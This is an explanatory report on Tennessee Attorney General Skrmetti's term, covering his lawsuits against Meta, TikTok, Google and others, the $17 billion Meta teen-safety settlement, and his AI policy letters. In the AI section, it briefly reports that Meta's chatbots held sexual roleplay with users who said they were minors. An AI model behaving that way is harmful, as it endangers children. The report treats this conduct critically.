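Skrmetti had spent very little time in court as chief deputy and expected the same as attorney general. He expected to appear occasionally in major consumer protection cases in multidistrict litigation, where Tennessee was a lead state and he might help settle the case or resolve a large issue. He could also imagine appearing in a case in a field he already knew, where the attorney general's presence might add "helpful gravitas". Otherwise, he thought the lawyers who handled a case every day would argue it better.

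Skrmetti told the court that his contacts around the country could help him follow Slatery as "a national leader in the consumer protection community". Besides his work on the opioid settlement, Slatery had won the Kelley-Wyman Award, a national honor for attorneys general, according to News From The States' *Tennessee Attorney General Slatery won't seek a second term* (2022). He had also challenged a federal COVID-19 vaccine requirement for private businesses and joined a brief supporting Texas's challenge to the 2020 presidential election results. Skrmetti likewise planned to combine consumer protection with resistance to the federal government.

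Skrmetti listed his work on big tech and antitrust as experience, but he did not name technology companies or artificial intelligence as priorities for his term.

### A term that outlasts the governor

Skrmetti's term runs until August 31, 2030, under the Tennessee Supreme Court's appointment order, *In re* (2022), well after Governor Lee leaves office. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican US senator, won the November 2026 election for governor with 45.5% of the vote to Democrat Jerri Green's 43% (Skinner, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*, 2026). She will be inaugurated on January 16, 2027, according to Motycka's *The Quiet Race to Be Blackburn's Senate Replacement*.

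Blackburn has already begun choosing her administration, but she had no part in appointing the attorney general who will defend it in court for more than three and a half years. She kept the tourism and agriculture commissioners and picked Todd Kaestner to run the finance department, according to Masters, in *Gov.-Elect Marsha Blackburn Announces Personnel Updates* (2026). She also named Russell Thomas general counsel, Skrmetti's old job, according to Focal News' *Blackburn Keeps Tourism and Agriculture Chiefs* (2026).

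The 2026 elections did not affect his position either. Democrats took five attorney general posts from Republicans in other states (O'Brien, *Democrats swipe 5 attorney general posts. What's next?*, 2026). Vanderbilt political scientist John Geer told Skinner that Tennessee had shifted 10 to 12 points toward the Democrats, but its attorney general was not on the ballot.

The three proposed constitutional amendments on Tennessee's November 2026 ballot concerned property tax, victims' rights and bail, according to the Tennessee Farm Bureau's *2026 Election* (2025). None concerned how the state picks its attorney general. Because the legislature's amendments go to voters only when they elect a governor, the next chance to change the method is in November 2030, two months after Skrmetti's term ends. The justices will therefore have to reappoint him or choose his successor under the present method.

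## Technology, consumer protection and AI in the office's work, 2022–2026

Skrmetti took over several unfinished technology cases when he became attorney general in September 2022, including the multistate investigation of Instagram and the TikTok inquiry that had become public that March. By October 2023 Tennessee was in court over what it considered TikTok's inadequate responses to investigators, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN AG Skrmetti Leads Coalition in Filing Lawsuits* (2023). In August 2026 Skrmetti told NewsChannel 5 that the office was still fighting TikTok and expected to sue other companies.

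He also inherited an antitrust suit over Google's app store. The states alleged that Google had illegally monopolized Android app distribution and in-app payment processing. They claimed that its contracts kept rival app stores from being preloaded on Android devices and that it bought off developers who might have opened their own stores. Google settled for $700 million in 2023. Skrmetti was still Slatery's deputy when the states sued in 2021, although NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee Attorney General announces historic $700 million settlement in Google lawsuit* counts him among the attorneys general who filed the suit.

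Skrmetti began his own investigation of Ticketmaster in November 2022, after the company's website buckled during an early sale of tickets for Taylor Swift's tour. He looked into whether Ticketmaster had broken consumer protection or antitrust law. The antitrust theory was that a dominant seller has little reason to improve its service or hold down its fees. In May 2024 Tennessee joined the US Justice Department and other states in suing Ticketmaster's parent, Live Nation. They argued that Live Nation used its power over concert promotion and venues to keep out competing ticket sellers. The Tennessee Attorney General's Office describes the state's role in the case as ongoing.

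### The case against Meta

Skrmetti sued Meta on October 24, 2023, under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act. In *$17 Billion and Counting*, the law firm Baker Donelson dates the suit to 2024, perhaps because the state filed an unredacted version of its complaint that January.

About 42 states sued Meta on the same day. Most joined a single federal lawsuit, but Tennessee and seven other jurisdictions sued in their own courts. Skrmetti and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, a Democrat, had led the nationwide investigation behind the suits. Suing in Nashville allowed Skrmetti to bring a claim under Tennessee law before a Tennessee jury. His trial began about a month before the federal one.

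Tennessee claimed that Meta had deliberately designed Instagram to be addictive to children, knew it was harming them, and told the public it was safe. In its complaint, quoted in Axios' *Tennessee sues Meta* (2023), the state called Instagram "an addiction machine targeted at people under eighteen." It objected to autoplaying videos, the short videos called Reels, push notifications, and disappearing posts.

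No statute banned these features, so Skrmetti challenged them under consumer protection law, which covers what a company tells its customers and what it leaves out. "We had evidence that they were misleading the public," he told NewsChannel 5. The state therefore had to show a gap between what Meta knew and what it said, and it relied heavily on Meta's own research to do so.

The Tennessee Attorney General (2024) made some of that research public by releasing the unredacted complaint. In one study, Meta's researchers wrote that teenagers had an "addicts' narrative" about Instagram and felt powerless to resist it. In another, 48% of teenage girls often or always compared their appearance with others' on the platform. Meta also found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted advances within the previous week and 8.4% had seen content about self-harm. The state alleged that Meta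 never disclosed these last two figures.

Meta had promoted its "Time Spent" tools as a way for users and parents to manage Instagram use. The state also claimed that Meta learned the tools' data was inaccurate but kept offering them because withdrawing a wellness feature would look bad. This is closer to an ordinary consumer protection claim, since it concerns a product that allegedly did not work as advertised. Another allegation was that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg personally intervened to make available filters that imitated plastic surgery, against the advice of employees and nearly all the outside experts Meta had consulted. That allegation is more about whether Meta's executives knowingly accepted a risk to children.

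Meta denied the allegations and said it had spent a decade building safe default settings for teenagers and simple tools for parents. According to JURIST's *Tennessee takes Meta to trial over Instagram addiction allegations* (2026), it also relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Tennessee's focus on design and on Meta's own statements was partly a way to avoid that defense. This approach works best for the statements, because Meta wrote them. Autoplay is harder to separate from users' posts, because its effect on a child depends partly on what the next video shows.

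Jury selection began in the Davidson County Chancery Court on July 20, 2026. Opening statements began on July 27, according to CVN (2026), which recorded the trial. The state's lawyers told jurors that Meta's employees had seen the harm in the company's research but the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*. The state's case centered on internal documents (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center*). Meta opened its defense with the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm, who testified that protecting children also protected the company's profits (Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*).

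The jury was to decide only whether Meta had broken the law. If the jury found that it had, a judge would then have set the penalties, up to $1,000 per violation, and considered ordering changes to Instagram. The total penalty would have depended on how the judge counted violations. A million violations, for example, could have cost Meta $1 billion.

### The $17 billion settlement

On August 26, 2026, about four weeks into the Nashville trial and before a verdict, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories.

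Meta was facing cases in several courts by then. In March a New Mexico jury had imposed $375 million in penalties for misleading consumers and endangering children. A federal trial in Oakland, California, had opened on August 18, and Zuckerberg was due to testify. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties in that case could reach $1.4 trillion, but legal experts thought this unlikely if not impossible, according to Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*.

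Accounts differ on where the talks began. Baker Donelson says they began in the middle of the Oakland trial and that Tennessee and other states joined later. NewsChannel 5 reported that Skrmetti began negotiations in Nashville and that Tennessee and Colorado coordinated the states. The parties announced a long and detailed agreement only eight days into the Oakland trial, so some of the bargaining may well have happened earlier.

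The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion over ten years. Meta's figure of about $18 billion includes a separate deal with Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). About 70% of the money, or $12 billion, is certain. Half of the rest depends on YouTube adopting similar protections and making a matching payment, and the other half depends on TikTok doing the same.

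Tennessee's share of the Meta settlement is $751.9 million (Axios, 2026, *Tennessee will get $751.9 million from Meta settlement*), more than twice the average maximum of $333 million per jurisdiction (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). If the 70% rule applies equally to every state, about $526 million of Tennessee's share is guaranteed. The money goes into a new Children's Digital Protection Fund, which can pay for research, mental health treatment and law enforcement work to protect minors (Friedman, 2026, *Tennessee to receive $750M of $17B Facebook, Instagram settlement*).

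Meta also agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for users under 18:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across both apps, with prompts to stop after every 15 minutes of continuous use and when they reach 60 and 90 minutes.
- The apps block them from midnight to 6 a.m. and mute most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days.
- Meta hides the number of likes by default, blocks extreme makeup filters, and lets teenagers turn off autoplay and choose a feed that its algorithms do not personalize.
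- Within a year Meta must have a system for checking users' ages, which outside testers will certify annually.

The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) calls the daily time limit a "hard cap", but Meta (2026) describes it as a default that a teenager can turn off with a parent's permission. Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit and the night block.

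Most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block last five. If Meta's competitors adopt the new standard, those two terms would also last ten years, the daily limit would fall to one hour per app, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. An independent auditor will report on Meta's compliance to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, and the courts can enforce the terms. Individuals cannot sue over violations of the agreement, though they and school districts keep any claims of their own. The federal judge in Oakland approved the deal the day it was announced, after pressing the lawyers on its details, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

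Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It presented the deal as a continuation of its work on teen safety and argued that TikTok and YouTube should accept the same limits, because limits on one app would only send teenagers to another. Skrmetti also thought the agreement could set the standard for other technology platforms, saying, "The rest of Big Tech needs to catch up to Meta" (Compton, 2026, *Meta’s $18B settlement could be first ‘domino’ for Big Tech*).

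Florida refused to join and accused the other states of settling for "peanuts". The guaranteed $12 billion comes to about $1.2 billion a year, or roughly 2% of Meta's 2025 profit of $60 billion. New Mexico, which also stayed out, later won a $25 billion judgment against Meta, though that case was about data privacy.

Keller objected instead that the conditional payments give state officials a financial reason to impose particular rules on Meta's competitors, an arrangement for which she found no precedent. Similarly, TikTok's September settlement with Alabama gives the state $116.2 million, and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. Keller also argued that the First Amendment would bar many of these rules if legislatures passed them as laws, and that private settlements let states impose them anyway, without meaningful public oversight. Her argument seriously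 challenges Skrmetti's method, because much of what he won in the settlement goes well beyond correcting misleading statements.

Tennessee also gave up the chance to have a jury decide whether Instagram's design and Meta's silence about its research broke state law. The state accepted national terms instead of the specific changes it had requested. Neither Meta's summary nor Maryland's lists a separate restriction on disappearing posts, one of Tennessee's original targets. But the protections cover nearly the whole country, which a Tennessee judge could not have ordered, and Meta has no verdict to appeal.

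### Roblox and BlackRock

Skrmetti's office sued Roblox, an online gaming platform popular with young children, on December 18, 2025, claiming that the company had misled parents about how well it protected children from sexual predators. As in the Meta case, the state wanted to hold a platform responsible for its own safety claims, even though other users committed the abuse. The office lists the suit among its main efforts to protect young people but does not report a result.

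He also applied consumer protection law to finance. In December 2023 Tennessee sued the asset manager BlackRock, alleging that it had misled consumers about how much environmental and social goals influenced its investments. BlackRock settled in January 2025. The office counts the case as a victory over one of the world's most powerful companies, although the practical result was that BlackRock agreed to disclose more about how it votes as a shareholder.

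### How AI entered the agenda

Skrmetti took his first significant step on artificial intelligence in 2023, when he and 22 other attorneys general wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that was gathering views on AI policy. They asked for transparency, reliable testing, and government oversight and enforcement for high-risk uses, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Federal Agency to Prioritize Transparent, Risk-Based Approach*.

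He took a more prominent role in May 2025, after House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations to a budget bill. With the attorneys general of Colorado, New Hampshire and Vermont, he led a letter opposing the ban, which 36 others signed. Skrmetti argued that state and federal efforts together had been "at best, barely enough" to protect consumers from big tech companies, and that AI amplified every existing risk and added new ones. The signatories also objected that Congress was offering no federal rules to replace the state laws it would suspend (Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (2025)).

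Supporters of a single national rule argue that AI products cross state lines and that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty different sets of requirements. Start-ups may not be able to afford the lawyers that large companies can, and supporters fear that the United States will lose ground to China as a result. Skrmetti objected to removing the states' powers, though not to national standards themselves, because Congress had passed little of its own and states often see new harms first. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop the ban on state AI rules from the bill.

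Shortly before House Republicans proposed the ban, reporters found that Meta's AI assistant held sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. One chatbot, using the voice of the wrestler and actor John Cena, narrated a sexual scene to someone who claimed to be a 14-year-old girl. Skrmetti joined 27 other attorneys general in asking Meta whether it had intentionally removed safeguards. He warned that if Congress suspended state AI laws, this would be "just the first of many AI-based horrors" (Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025)).

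That August he led 44 attorneys general in writing to AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot platform Character.AI. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), internal documents showed that Meta had authorized its assistants to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. Skrmetti distinguished between an algorithm that goes wrong, which a company can fix, and executives who approve such conduct in advance. Advance approval is much closer to the evidence he was using in the Instagram case. The attorneys general warned the companies, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They admitted that governments had acted too slowly on social media and said they would not repeat the mistake.

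In 2026 the argument over federal preemption moved to bills on children's safety. In February, Skrmetti helped lead a group of 40 attorneys general who objected to the House version of the Kids Online Safety Act because it could override existing and future state laws. They preferred the Senate version, which would impose a duty of care on platforms and let states enforce stronger rules. Skrmetti said the Senate had struck the right balance by "setting strong national standards while respecting states' ability to act", according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Congress to Pass Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

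In May he opposed another House bill, the KIDS Act, on similar grounds. The Tennessee Attorney General (2026) warned that it would broadly displace state laws on social media, gaming and AI chatbots. Skrmetti said it would "hand Big Tech a shield instead of setting a standard". In 2025 he could argue that Congress was offering no rules at all, but against the House bills he had to make the harder case that the federal rules were too weak to justify limiting state law.

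Skrmetti's AI work has mostly concerned products already on the market and their effects on children and consumers. Tennessee was not among the listed signatories when 26 attorneys general asked Congress in September 2026 to regulate AI development.

In October 2026 Skrmetti and other attorneys general filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, asking the court to address safety and privacy problems before any sale of the company or its data. The company's Character.AI platform lets users talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, cartoon characters and therapists, and it holds millions of users' private conversations, some about mental health. Skrmetti said the platform was connected to multiple child suicides and that AI companies could not use bankruptcy as an "end run" around consumer protection law (Tennessee Attorney General, 2026). The notice reserves the states' rights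 but does not by itself prove that the company broke the law.

### *United States v. Skrmetti* and investigative powers

In his most famous case, *United States v. Skrmetti*, Skrmetti defended a 2023 Tennessee law that bans puberty blockers and hormones for minors as treatments for gender dysphoria. The Biden administration and several families argued that the law discriminated by sex, because doctors could still prescribe the same drugs to minors for other conditions. Skrmetti's office answered that the law distinguished patients by age and medical purpose and protected children from risky, irreversible treatment. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3. The dissenters thought it did classify patients by sex and that the majority should have examined it more strictly. Skrmetti's investigations have also caused disputes over health care. In 2023 transgender patients objected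 after Vanderbilt University Medical Center gave his office their medical records, which the office said it needed to investigate possible billing fraud. Planned Parenthood went to court in 2026 to challenge another of his investigations. The power to demand records before suing helps an attorney general build a case, and much of the Meta complaint relied on confidential material from the states' investigation. But when the demand goes to a health care provider, it can threaten patients' privacy before anyone has proved a violation.
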